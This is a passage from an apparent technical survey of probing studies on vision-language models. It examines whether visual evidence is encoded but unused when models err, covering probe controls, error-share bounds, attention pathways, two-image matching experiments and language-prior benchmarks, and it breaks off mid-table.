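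If a probe scores 74% with real labels and 70% with shuffled ones, most of its accuracy is not evidence about the model. Zhang counted a trained probe of image regions only if its selectivity, the gap between those two scores, was at least 5 percentage points. Near-copies of an image can also inflate a probe's score when they are split between the training and test data, so *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) keeps the original and altered versions of each picture in the same set.

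Most of the readouts in the studies by Fu and by Liu, Kamath and their colleagues pass this test because they involve no training. The Go-board probe was trained, but it worked on boards with more than twice as many stones as any board in its training data, which memorisation cannot explain.

A second check is to remove the image. Zhang cites Liao and colleagues (2026), who found that without this check, probes can overstate how much a model relies on the image. For example, the probes in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL to predict how concrete a word's meaning was. They did about as well with a white or random-noise image as with no image, because the information they used came from the text.

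Models can often answer correctly without the image. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), accuracy on ordinary questions averaged more than 95% when noise replaced the pictures. The effect varies by question type. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) found that, with grey or noise images, a model kept 51.1% of its original accuracy on questions that offered a choice but 32.0% on questions about relations. A probe at the answer position could pick up guesses made without the image, so *Mirage Probes* compares its probes with a simple classifier given only the text.

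Readouts from visual tokens are safer, because the question comes too late to affect them, but they may still use something other than the intended evidence. Zhang replaced everything in the matching photographs with grey except the drawn markers. In InternVL3.5-8B, a readout still found 78.0% of the low-level matches, compared with 80.4% on the full marked images. Matching points probably tend to lie at similar places in both photographs, so a readout can find many matches from position alone. Fu and colleagues used marked images from the same collection and tested blank images on the full models, not on the readouts. Some of DINOv2's 81.9% may therefore reflect position. The models could also have used position but did not, so the gap between the readouts and the models' answers remains. However, it is weaker evidence that the encoder captured the visual match.

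Testing a probe with the image removed does not reveal every shortcut. Suppose a probe is trained to read the colour of objects in ordinary photographs. If the visual tokens identify a fire hydrant but not its colour, the probe can learn to output "red" for every hydrant. It would fail on a blank image, which would wrongly suggest that it reads colour from the tokens. The probe also needs to be tested on examples where the usual answer is wrong, such as yellow hydrants.

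*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses pairs of edits for this purpose. One edit changes the target, and with it the right answer, while the background stays the same. The other changes the background but not the target. The measure is

ratio = change in the readout after the background edit / change after the target edit

A ratio below 1 means the readout responds more to the target than to its surroundings. The Go boards meet this standard fairly well by design, since the stones' positions were random and no number of stones was more typical than another. The depth task meets it less well. Models scored around 60% on it with a blank image, so some answers must be predictable without seeing the image, but that can't fully explain readouts of 84% to 89%.

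A model that encodes the right answer may still answer wrongly because it is biased toward choosing "A". If so, a simple adjustment to its letter scores might close the gap. Zhang fitted such an adjustment and found that it changed accuracy on real photographs by at most 2.6 points, so letter bias is unlikely to explain most of what Fu and colleagues found. Their readouts also had the advantage of being given the locations of the marked points.

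Even a probe that passes all these checks supports, but does not prove, the conclusion that most errors involve encoded evidence, as Veikherman and colleagues point out about their own estimate.

### Large patterns and tiny objects

The probing evidence is strongest for questions that need little fine detail. Choosing the closer of two objects takes one bit of information, and choosing one of four points takes two. Reading a five-character code like those in Vohra and Xu's eye exam takes about 22 bits. An encoder could easily preserve enough information for the first two tasks but not for the third.

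These studies also used mostly large targets. Takishita and colleagues kept only objects that covered at least 20% of the picture, or at least about 115 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens. Each Go stone filled a whole token, while the car in Vohra and Xu's drone photograph was a fifth of a token wide. For art style, Liu, Kamath and colleagues averaged the value tokens over the entire image. The failures Fu and colleagues list include a dog's ear and some distant vehicles, which they suggest may be too small for the encoder to represent accurately.

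When a model misreads a tiny sign, its encoder's success on depth or matching tasks is weak evidence that the visual tokens contain the word. To find out, researchers would have to probe the tokens that cover the sign, using words that are hard to guess from the scene.

A probe can also miss information that the model holds, depending on which states it reads. One of the probes in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), which examines questions about documents, averages the states of all the image's tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, an object covering three tokens would contribute about 0.5% of such an average, so its identity could be lost from the average while remaining in the three tokens. *Foveated Probes* illustrates the same problem: its whole-image readouts change more when the background changes than when the target does.

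Some detail seems to be lost before it reaches the language model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study that used linear probes on two compressing connectors like BLIP-2's and found that neither preserved fine-grained spatial information.

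## What share of errors have the needed evidence encoded?

Probes have shown that models sometimes answer wrongly even though they encoded the right answer, but not how often. For questions about an object's colour, material or shape, Veikherman and colleagues estimated that the right answer was encoded in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The bounds depend on an assumption about how often the probe is wrong. They report no separate results for small objects, where the resolution account is strongest.

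### The quantity and the data

For each question, let φ be 1 if the model's internal representations contain enough evidence to support the right answer, and 0 if they do not. The quantity of interest is

μ = P(φ = 1 | the answer is wrong)

or, in words, the share of wrong answers for which the model had encoded the evidence. Nobody can observe φ directly. Veikherman and colleagues therefore estimate μ by the share of wrong answers in which a probe finds the evidence.

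Their photographs come from Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), a dataset that Pham, Kafle and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild*. VAW labels 260,895 objects with attributes they have and attributes they lack, so a car may be labelled "red" and "not blue". Veikherman and colleagues sampled 6,074 images and merged the finer labels into 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes. They left out ambiguous cases, such as objects with two colours or images with two differently coloured cars. Each question named the object, listed the possible values in random order and asked for exactly one.

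### From word ranks to a verdict

Suppose the question is about the colour of a traffic light, and the light is red. The researchers select the visual tokens inside the light's annotated region and apply the logit lens to each one at every layer of the language model, which ranks the whole vocabulary. Because of the causal mask, these ranks depend only on the image. The score of one token at one layer is

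s = (rival colours that rank below "red") / (all rival colours)

With 11 colours, the token scores 0.8 if "red" outranks eight of the other 10. The vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and the score for "red" uses the highest-ranked version.

Averaging the scores over the region leaves one number per layer. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability:

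p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − w₁S₁ − … − w_L·S_L))

Here S₁ to S_L are the averages for the L layers. The researchers fit the constants b and w₁ to w_L on labelled objects, using attributes the objects have as positive examples and attributes they lack as negative ones. They count a probability of 0.5 or more as evidence. The most accurate version has a separate regression for each colour, material or shape. Each regression has only a few dozen inputs, too few for it to memorise facts about particular objects.

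A second probe checks for the object itself. It measures what share of the entire vocabulary ranks below the object's name, and learns to distinguish the object's region from the rest of the image. The combined probe finds evidence only if both individual probes do.

The researchers measured each probe's accuracy by its AUC. For the attribute probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In LLaVA, the attribute probe's AUC was 0.97 for both colour and material and 0.91 for shape. In Qwen, it was 0.94 for both colour and material and 0.87 for shape. Shape was probably hardest because a small patch can show that a table is red or wooden, but not that it is round.

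Attention worked better than word ranks for finding the object. A probe using attention from the object's name to the image reached an AUC of 1.00 in LLaVA and 0.96 in Qwen, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for ranks. Attention was much less informative about attributes, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.83 in LLaVA. This fits the earlier evidence that attention maps can show where an object is without showing what the tokens there encode. Combining the attention probe for objects with the rank probe for attributes gave the best overall AUCs, 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

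### Bounds on the true share

Let d be the share of wrong answers in which the probe finds evidence. Because the probe makes mistakes, d may differ from μ. The difference depends on two rates, both measured among wrong answers:

- the hit rate h, the probability that the probe finds evidence when it is there
- the rejection rate r, the probability that the probe finds none when none is there

The cases in which the probe finds nothing are of two kinds, missed evidence and correct rejections:

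1 − d = (1 − h)·μ + r·(1 − μ)

The first term cannot be negative, so 1 − d is at least r·(1 − μ). Rearranging gives the lower bound:

μ ≥ 1 − (1 − d) / r

The cases in which the probe does find evidence give the upper bound in the same way. They consist of hits and false alarms, d = h·μ + (1 − r)·(1 − μ), so d is at least h·μ and

μ ≤ d / h

Epidemiologists use the same algebra to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In this notation, the formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* is

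μ = (d + r − 1) / (h + r − 1)

Setting h to 1 gives the lower bound, a worst case in which the probe never misses evidence and all its mistakes are false alarms. Setting r to 1 gives the upper bound.

Neither h nor r is observable, because both depend on φ. Veikherman and colleagues replace them with rates from altered images. For r, they add noise to the object and count how often the probe finds no evidence. For h, they blur everything outside the object's box and count how often the probe finds evidence. This requires an assumption they call probe dominance. When the original image's representations lack the evidence, the probe must find none at least as often as it does on the noisy images. When they contain the evidence, the probe must find it at least as often as on the blurred images.

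For LLaVA, d is 0.844 and the published lower bound is 0.775. Putting these into the formula gives

r = (1 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.775) = 0.156 / 0.225 ≈ 0.69

So the probe must have found no evidence in about 69% of the wrong answers after the researchers added noise. The same calculation for Qwen gives 0.30 / 0.39, or about 77%. Both percentages are calculated here from the published estimates and bounds.

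The noise behind these figures is strong. At the chosen setting, each colour value x of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes

√0.7 · x + √0.3 · ε

where ε is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of 0.55, more than half the range from black to full brightness, although people can still identify the object. As the noise setting rose from 0% to 90%, the share of LLaVA's original errors in which the probe found evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%. The probe therefore depends heavily on the object's own pixels. LLaVA's error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%.

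Blurring the surroundings had little effect, raising detection from 86.5% to 88.8% and lowering the error rate to 36.6%. The upper bound from these figures is about 97% (86.5 / 88.8), which rules out very little.

### Directing attention to the object

If the model encodes the evidence but doesn't use it, increasing its attention to the object should correct some answers. Veikherman and colleagues added 2 to the pre-softmax attention score between every text token and every visual token in the object's region, in all layers and heads. This multiplies the region's attention weights by e², or about 7.4, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A region that had 10% of a head's attention would then have about 45%.

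They chose the constant by measuring what share of correct answers the change made wrong. The share was 3.3% with a constant of 1, 4.7% with 2 and 10.0% with 3, so they used 2, the largest value that kept it below 5%.

The boost corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. This supports the probe, because its results partly predict which errors the model can correct when it has better access to the object. However, object size could also explain the difference. Larger objects cover more visual tokens, which may make their attributes easier for the probe to detect and the boost more effective.

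Unless the 12% were corrected by luck, the probe missed evidence in those cases, because the boost changes what the text tokens read but adds nothing to the visual tokens. The true share would then be higher than the lower bound. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained even after the boost pointed the model at the object, so either the model failed at a later step or the evidence was weaker than the probe indicated.

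### What the probe receives that the model does not

The combined probe is a privileged readout because it is given the object's region, while the model has to find the object from its name. This can make a large difference. On Zhang's squiggle task, a readout from Qwen3-VL-8B that received the marked locations was 100% accurate, compared with 41% for the model. The readout was already near 100% at the vision encoder's output, because the matching shapes were identical pixel for pixel. Its accuracy showed that the image contained the answer, but not how much of that information reached the point where the model produces its answer.

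Veikherman and colleagues' estimate includes errors in which the model never picked out the right object. They count these errors as failures to use the evidence, which is consistent with the readout account, but the remedy would be a better search for the object.

Models may also look in the right area but take a colour from the wrong part of it. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a model that correctly called a printed "9" green, although the digit's own token showed no sign of green at any layer. The model still answered "green" when the researchers recoloured the digit blue, but when they changed the colour around the digit, the answer changed with it. Background could similarly affect the probe's results, because a box around a thin or irregular object includes some of it.

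The list of possible values gives the probe no advantage, since the model's prompt contains the same list. But the model must choose among 11 colours, while the probe tests only the correct one. Suppose "brown" ranks first and "red" second at every token of a red wall. "Red" still scores 0.9, and the probe may count this as evidence even if the model answered "brown", because the method does not require the correct value to outrank the model's answer. Some of the errors counted as encoded may therefore be mixed cases, in which the evidence was present but weak.

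As a rough illustration, an AUC of 0.97 means that the probe scores the true colour above one other colour 97% of the time. If ten such comparisons were independent, the true colour would score above all ten others only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). The comparison with the model would be fairer if the probe had to choose among all the colours.

The probe also uses every layer. In Qwen, evidence for colour rises sharply near the end of the language model, where few layers remain to move it from the visual tokens to the answer position.

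### Typical colours and the lower bound

A probe might indicate that the visual tokens encode a table's material when they encode only that the object is a table. Because many tables are wooden, the probe may rank "wood" above "plastic" even if the grain is too blurred to see.

Such a cue could violate the assumption behind the lower bound. Noise damages the table's outline as well as its grain, so the probe can no longer use the cue and rejects more often. The outline is intact in the original image, so the probe may accept. The rejection rate measured with noise would then be higher than the true rate, making the lower bound too high.

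Visual tokens do contain cues of this kind. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected pictures of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas, converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They then trained probes to name the typical colour and tested them on kinds of object not used in training. A probe of CLIP was right 41.5% of the time, compared with 14% for always naming the most common colour. Probes of the visual tokens inside three vision-language models reached 41% to 43%. In a separate test with recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, probes of the greyscale images recovered the typical colour but not the new one.

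These probes learned to predict typical colours, while Veikherman and colleagues' probe uses only the ranks of colour words. Chen and colleagues' result shows that the cue exists, but not that it affects those ranks. LLaVA's answers suggest that typical values help on these questions. The model was still right 25.3% of the time with 90% noise, which Veikherman and colleagues say makes the answer unrecoverable from the object. Guessing would be right 20% of the time for shape, 9% for colour and 7% for material.

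There are also reasons to think that the cue inflates the estimate only modestly. A model that relies on typical values will mostly be right about typical objects, so its errors should include many unusual ones, such as plastic tables. For these, the cue favours the wrong value, which makes the probe less likely to find evidence for the right one. Pham and colleagues also made sure that VAW had at least 50 labels, positive or negative, for every combination of object kind and attribute that occurred at least once. Most of the negative labels came from this step, so they describe plausible combinations, such as a table that could have been wooden but was not. A probe that relied only on the kind of object would struggle to reach an AUC of 0.97 on such labels. But the bound needs the rejection rate among errors without evidence, and a high AUC over all the test objects does not establish that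 rate.

The table shows how the lower bound would change if the true rejection rate were lower than the noise test implies. The figures come from applying the formula above to the published estimates.

| True rejection rate | Lower bound, LLaVA (%) | Lower bound, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As implied by the noise test (69% and 77%) | 77.5 | 61.0 |
| 60% | 74 | 50 |
| 50% | 69 | 40 |
| 40% | 61 | 25 |
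| 30% | 48 | 0 |

LLaVA's result is fairly robust. The needed evidence would be encoded in more than half of its errors as long as the probe rejected at least 32% of the cases without evidence. For Qwen, the rejection rate would have to be above 60%. These thresholds are worst cases because they assume that the probe never misses evidence. If the probe rejected 50% of the cases without evidence and detected 90% of the cases with it, the full formula would put the share of errors with encoded evidence at 86% for LLaVA and 50% for Qwen.

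A direct test would be to run the probe on greyscale objects. If the probe still found evidence for "yellow" in a grey banana, the size of that effect would show how much to correct the estimate.

### Small objects and other kinds of question

Veikherman and colleagues do not report results by object size or state a minimum size. VAW contains many small objects. When Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) cleaned the dataset for *Vision-language Assisted Attribute Learning*, they discarded objects smaller than 50 by 50 pixels and were left with 170,407 objects, about a third fewer than in the original. At full size, a 50-by-50-pixel object covers about three of Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens. The 6,074 images may include objects too small for the visual tokens to capture well, but the published averages don't show whether the needed evidence is encoded less often for those objects.

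The questions also require little detail. Choosing one of 11 colours takes about 3.5 bits and choosing one of 15 materials about 3.9, far less than reading a short code. Veikherman and colleagues say that questions about counts or relations between objects would need an extended probe. They also note that when a question requires outside knowledge, a wrong answer may reflect a missing fact, so their method could not separate the two kinds of failure.

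Evidence from driving scenes suggests the share would be lower for small, distant objects. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* used pairs of simulated street images that differed in a single fact, such as whether a pedestrian was present. The researchers trained linear probes on six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. In the later layers of the vision encoders, the probes detected objects almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres but less well at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, a traffic barrel covered about 0.07% of the image. At 20 metres or more, the encoders held too little information for probes to tell which of a vehicle's two indicator lights was on.

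The researchers concluded that the vision encoder was the main bottleneck at long distances. Their probes may exaggerate how much information the encoder loses, because most of them averaged the visual tokens over the whole image, which dilutes a small object. In one model, Ovis2.5, the probe's accuracy for an object 50 metres away rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model, after correction for guessing. Later layers cannot add information about the image, so the encoder must have preserved more than the first probes could detect.

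## Where on the way to the answer is the evidence lost?

Veikherman and colleagues looked for the evidence in the object's visual tokens, so their estimates do not show where the evidence was lost on the way to the answer. Because the remedy depends on where the loss happens, researchers have tried to follow the evidence through the language model.

### Two routes to the answer position

Evidence can reach the answer position straight from the visual tokens, on the direct pathway, or through the question's tokens, on the text-mediated pathway.

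Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for the route by blocking attention in four LLaVA models. They used six types of question about everyday scenes, kept only those a model had answered correctly, and measured

relative change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the answer before and after blocking. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, stopping the question's tokens from reading the image in the earliest layers cut the probability by about 60% on average. Doing so around layer 10 cut it by about 21% on four of the six types. The first drop came mainly from the surroundings of the object in question and the second from the object itself. Stopping the answer position from reading the image made little difference on most types, so the researchers concluded that visual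 information passes through the question.

However, blocking a route shows only whether a model can manage without it, not whether the model normally uses it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) therefore used activation patching in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They took pairs of images for which the same question has different answers, such as a photograph and its mirror image for a question about left and right. While the model processed one image, they replaced the states of all the question's tokens, in every layer, with those from its run on the other image. The visual tokens and the question's tokens then supported different answers. The table shows which answer Qwen3-VL-4B gave.

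| Question | Images | Follows the visual tokens (%) | Follows the question's tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | Drawn shapes | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| What is the object? | Natural images | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| Where is it relative to another object? | Drawn shapes | 2.0 | 98.0 |
| Where is it relative to another object? | Natural images | 8.6 | 91.4 |
| Where is it in the image? | Drawn shapes | 100.0 | 0.0 |
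| Where is it in the image? | Natural images | 10.1 | 89.9 |

The pathway therefore depends on the task and the image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model first has to identify which object the question refers to, which could explain the switch in the last two rows. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object recognition towards the text-mediated pathway, but rewording the question did not. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the pathway varies with the model, task and prompt.

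Qwen3-VL-4B normally recognises objects through the direct pathway, but blocking that pathway didn't lower its recognition accuracy at all. The model used the question's tokens instead, which also hold the answer. When Salazar and colleagues gave it an image of pure noise but inserted the question-token states from a run on the real photograph, it still recognised 81.9% of the objects.

LLaVA-1.5-7B was less flexible. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image cut its accuracy at recognizing drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. This may be why Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found the text-mediated pathway so dominant in LLaVA models.

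Kadir and Sonntag found that blocking visual heads at the answer position had no effect. Given the fallback, this means the model did not need to read the image from that position, but it may have been doing so before they intervened.

### Four measurements of a two-image match

The patching and LLaVA experiments covered only questions that the models answered correctly, so they show which routes work but not where errors arise. Zhang studied errors by asking models to match a point or shape labelled "REF" in one image to one of four candidates, labelled A to D, in a second image.

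In the squiggle task, both images contain the same four random closed curves in different positions, so the right candidate is an exact copy. A variant uses shapes that have names. Two other tasks use photographs. In one, made from the HPatches collection, the model must find the same point in two views of one scene. In the other, made from SPair-71k, it must find the same part on a different object of the same kind.

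The vision encoder processes the two images separately, so any comparison has to happen in the language model. Because of the causal mask, either the second image's tokens attend to the first image's, or some later position attends to both.

Zhang took four measurements:

- Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right letter has the highest score.
- Calibrated accuracy is the same share after a correction for the model's preferences among letters.
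- The answer-position probe is an input-matched probe of the state at that position.
- The region readout is a privileged readout that compares the visual tokens at REF with those at each candidate.

The calibration is a logistic regression fitted on separate examples. It gives each letter k the score

b(k) + Σ w(k,j) · log p(j)

where p(j) is the model's probability for letter j, the sum runs over the four letters, and b and w are fitted constants. If a model nearly always answers "A" but gives "C" a little more probability than usual when C is right, calibration can recover the answer.

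The simpler version of the region readout needs no training. It scores each candidate by

Σ max cos(u, v)

taking, for each token u in the REF region, the most similar token v in the candidate's region, and adding up these similarities. The second version is a trained probe, and Zhang reports whichever does better.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in percent, where guessing would give 25. Some entries come from adding or subtracting published differences.

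| Task | Accuracy | Calibrated accuracy | Answer-position probe | Region readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of squiggles | 41 | 43 | 64 | 100 |
| Same point in one scene | 77 | 78 | 80 | 86 |
| Same part of a different object | 44 | 46 | 43 | 60 |

On squiggles, there is a large gap between the probe and calibrated accuracy, so the answer position contains information about the match that the output does not reflect. On parts of different objects, that gap disappears, and the only large gap is between the region readout and the probe.

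### What a perfect readout of exact copies measures

The region readout's score of 100% on squiggles is weak evidence about the language model, because the copies are identical pixel for pixel. A program that compared the pixels at the marked locations would do just as well.

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) had used a readout of this kind to argue that models match things by naming them. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 29.0% of their squiggle questions correctly, while the readout answered 74.2%. With nameable shapes, the model reached 97.3% when it reasoned in writing, and the readout reached 100%. On squiggles, written reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because the model invented misleading descriptions. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles improved their matching.

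Zhang repeated the comparison with the input-matched probe. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe's accuracy exceeded the model's calibrated accuracy by 21.3 points on squiggles and 19.0 on nameable shapes. Names raised both the probe's accuracy and the model's, but left the gap between them almost unchanged. Zhang tested only direct answers, so it is unknown how much of the gap a model could close by naming the shapes in writing.

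### Exact copies: the match arrives but does not decide the answer

The gap on squiggles was between 15 and 25 points in every model Zhang tested except Qwen3-VL-2B, where it was 6. On photographs, the same procedure never beat calibrated accuracy by more than 2.6 points, which suggests that training a probe does not by itself produce a large gap. The probe also relied on the images, since its accuracy fell to 31.5% or less when Zhang replaced both with grey.

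For nameable shapes, Zhang also tested the steps separately. Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name the shape at REF, and when given a shape's name, it always found the matching letter. Multiplying the two success rates gives about 82%, but the model answered only 63% of the combined questions correctly.

To test whether the output uses what the probe reads, Zhang edited the state at the answer position. With four candidates, the probe's choice depends on only three dimensions of that state. Let h be the state, μ its average over many examples, and P the projection onto those three dimensions. The two edits were

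removal: h − P(h − μ)

amplification: h + (γ − 1) · P(h − μ), with γ = 2 or 4

Removing this signal should lower accuracy if the output relied on it, and amplifying it should raise accuracy if the output relied on it too weakly. Neither edit changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points, which was no larger than the effect of editing random sets of three dimensions. The model's answer therefore does not depend on the part of the state that the probe reads.

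The output may still depend on the match. Removing the probe's signal also made no difference on HPatches, where Qwen3-VL-8B answers 77% of questions correctly and must therefore get the match from another part of the state. A state can hold several copies of the same information, and a probe may find one that the model does not use.

The squiggle test was also not very sensitive. As a check, Zhang pushed the state directly towards a different letter, at eight times the natural size of the probe's signal. This switched only 2.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's squiggle answers and 3.8% of InternVL3.5-8B's. Random directions switched at most 0.4%, so an edit at that layer can affect the output. Zhang has not yet traced where the match is lost.

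*Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) reports a similar finding for single images. It applied the logit lens to models' wrong answers on POPE's yes-or-no questions. In 68% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model, the right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer. Inserting states from other runs at those layers almost never corrected the answer, so the paper concludes that the middle layers encode the answer without influencing the output.

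Neither part of this conclusion is well established. A middle layer favoured "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers biased towards "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern even if they encoded nothing about the object.

The patching test also could not have detected much. The inserted state always came from a question that had the opposite right answer and that the model had answered correctly. With only two possible answers, that opposite answer was the wrong answer the model was already giving, so even a state that fully controlled the output would have left the error in place. Patching one attention head in InternVL3-8B did correct 32% of a sample of 50 errors, but random noise of the same size corrected 14%, so part of the effect probably came from disturbing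 the model.

### Different objects: the match does not arrive

On SPair-71k, the answer-position probe did no better than the model, so the answer position held no correct answer that the model failed to output. The region readout did much better in all three models tested.

The visual tokens need not contain the match because the readout does the comparing, whereas the model has to make the comparison itself. Pang and colleagues similarly did the adding for their counting probe.

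To find the attention heads that compare the images, Zhang used squiggles to rank heads by how strongly a candidate's tokens attended to their copy in the first image, and selected 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

Blocking these heads is a crude test. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it pushed the size of the answer-position state outside its normal range on 49% of squiggle questions. On the rest, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, compared with 17.4 overall. Zhang therefore also spread each head's attention evenly over the first image. This kept the total attention the same but removed the information about where to look. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell as a result.

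| Model | Exact copies of squiggles | Same point in one scene | Same part of a different object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.2 | 32.2 | 2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 20.2 | 16.8 | −0.8 |

No intervention on a control set of heads lowered performance by more than 6.8 points. The models' answers therefore depend on the selected heads for copies and for views of one scene, but hardly at all for different objects.

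The heads' attention suggests why. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the right candidate attended to REF about 10 times as much as the wrong ones did on squiggles, 1.9 times as much on views of one scene, and only 1.3 times as much on different objects. REF was the only marked point in the first image, and the wrong candidates attended to it too. When Zhang drew identical unlabelled markers at the points that matched the wrong candidates, those candidates shifted their attention to their matching points.

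Sharpening the heads' attention did not raise accuracy on either set of photographs. If these heads limit the matching of different objects, they need to compare features other than the ones they compare now.

### Training only the comparison heads

Zhang then trained the selected heads on 2,000 SPair-71k questions, changing only how they compute queries and keys, which involved about 0.02% of the model's parameters. The table shows percent accuracy on new SPair-71k questions for this and other choices of what to train.

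| Part trained | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 | 35.4 |
| Comparison heads | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7 | 58.4 |
| Other heads with similar total attention between the images | 67.9 | 58.0 |
| All layers, with a similar number of parameters | 79.2 | 72.8 |

Training the comparison heads added 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 25 in InternVL3.5-8B. The training did not change the encoder or the connector, so the language model received the same visual tokens as before. For many of the original errors, those tokens must already have been good enough to answer correctly, which strongly supports the readout account on this task. Qwen3-VL-8B also ended up well above the 60% that the region readout had reached on a different set of questions, so a simple readout can underestimate what the visual tokens contain.

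The table gives much weaker support for the claim that the problem lies in these particular heads. Random heads in the same layers produced 25 of the 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 23 of the 25 in InternVL3.5-8B. The comparison heads' advantage over random heads was statistically reliable but only 3.6 and 2.1 points, respectively.

Better evidence comes from the models trained in all layers, where training didn't have to use those heads. Zhang copied only the comparison heads' attention weights from such a model into the untrained one. This reproduced 35% to 51% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and 21% to 30% in InternVL3.5-8B, while copying random heads' weights reproduced at most 7%. Restoring the old attention weights in the trained model had a smaller effect, removing at most 17% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and 5% in InternVL3.5-8B. Changing the comparison heads is therefore one of several ways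 training can improve matching.

The improvement carried over to HPatches, where training the comparison heads raised accuracy from 78.2% to 93.4% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 53.1% to 83.7% in InternVL3.5-8B. But the same heads are also used to compare squiggles, and training them lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on that task from 52.6% to 36.6%.

### Claims that rest on a probe alone

Decoding the right answer with a probe at one site doesn't show whether that information reached later parts of the model or affected the output.

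Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* that an intervention can also mislead. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, and repeated each question with a plain grey image. The table shows percentage accuracy when the choice was between two opposite directions.

| Direction | Probe | Model, real image | Model, grey image |
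|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

Amplifying the model's signal for above and below raised its accuracy from 59% to 79% without training, but the edit did this by strengthening a preference among the answers that did not depend on the picture. It added 19 points when the image was grey, nearly as much as the 21 it added with the real image. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model had knowledge it wasn't using.

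Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe was also detecting this preference, specifically a tendency to answer "above". The grey-image test does not establish that, because it shows what the model's answers depend on, not what the probe detects. A tendency that is the same for every question could not help a probe tell the two answers apart, so the probe must have used something that differs between questions, perhaps the objects they name or visual information that the model does not use.

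The last row shows a different kind of failure. The model was right less often with the image than without it, so the image was influencing its answers in the wrong direction. Sending more of the same evidence to the answer position might make these errors worse.

The errors in which Veikherman and colleagues found evidence may include cases where the evidence never reached the answer position, cases where it did but had no effect, and cases where the model misused it. Adding an input-matched probe at the answer position for the same errors would begin to separate these cases.

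### From two images to one

Zhang's percentages do not carry over to ordinary questions about one image. To give the colour of a traffic light, a model has to find one object and report one property, without comparing distant sets of tokens. Even when a question compares two things in the same image, the vision encoder can mix information between them before the language model begins, which it cannot do for separate images. All of Zhang's questions also use a drawn marker to indicate the reference, whereas users normally describe what they mean in words.

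The two-image tasks are more useful as proof that these breakdowns exist. They also rule out prior knowledge as the cause of the errors, which is hard to do with familiar objects. A random squiggle has no typical match, so a model that picks the wrong one cannot be falling back on what it has learned about the world. A model can therefore fail to use evidence even when no language prior overrides that evidence.

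## How does a language prior defeat evidence the model has encoded?

A model that has learned how many legs dogs usually have can give that number without using the picture, but it has no usual answer to give for a random squiggle. To find out how often models rely on the usual answer, researchers alter pictures of familiar things so that this answer is wrong.

On such pictures, even leading models mostly give the usual answer. Experiments on open models suggest that the altered detail often reaches the language model but raises the right answer's score too little for it to pass the usual answer, which the prior favors. These experiments do not establish whether the visual tokens encode the detail weakly or later layers make little use of it.

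### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built the VLMBias benchmark from seven kinds of altered picture. They gave 91 animals an extra leg and added stripes or rings to shoe and car logos. They changed the number of stars or stripes on flags, pieces on chessboards, and rows or columns on game boards. They altered six optical illusions so that the right answer was reversed, and put one odd cell into regularly patterned grids. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

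Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about the familiar pictures in their original form. The table shows their average results on the benchmark.

| Subject | Right answer (%) | Usual but wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
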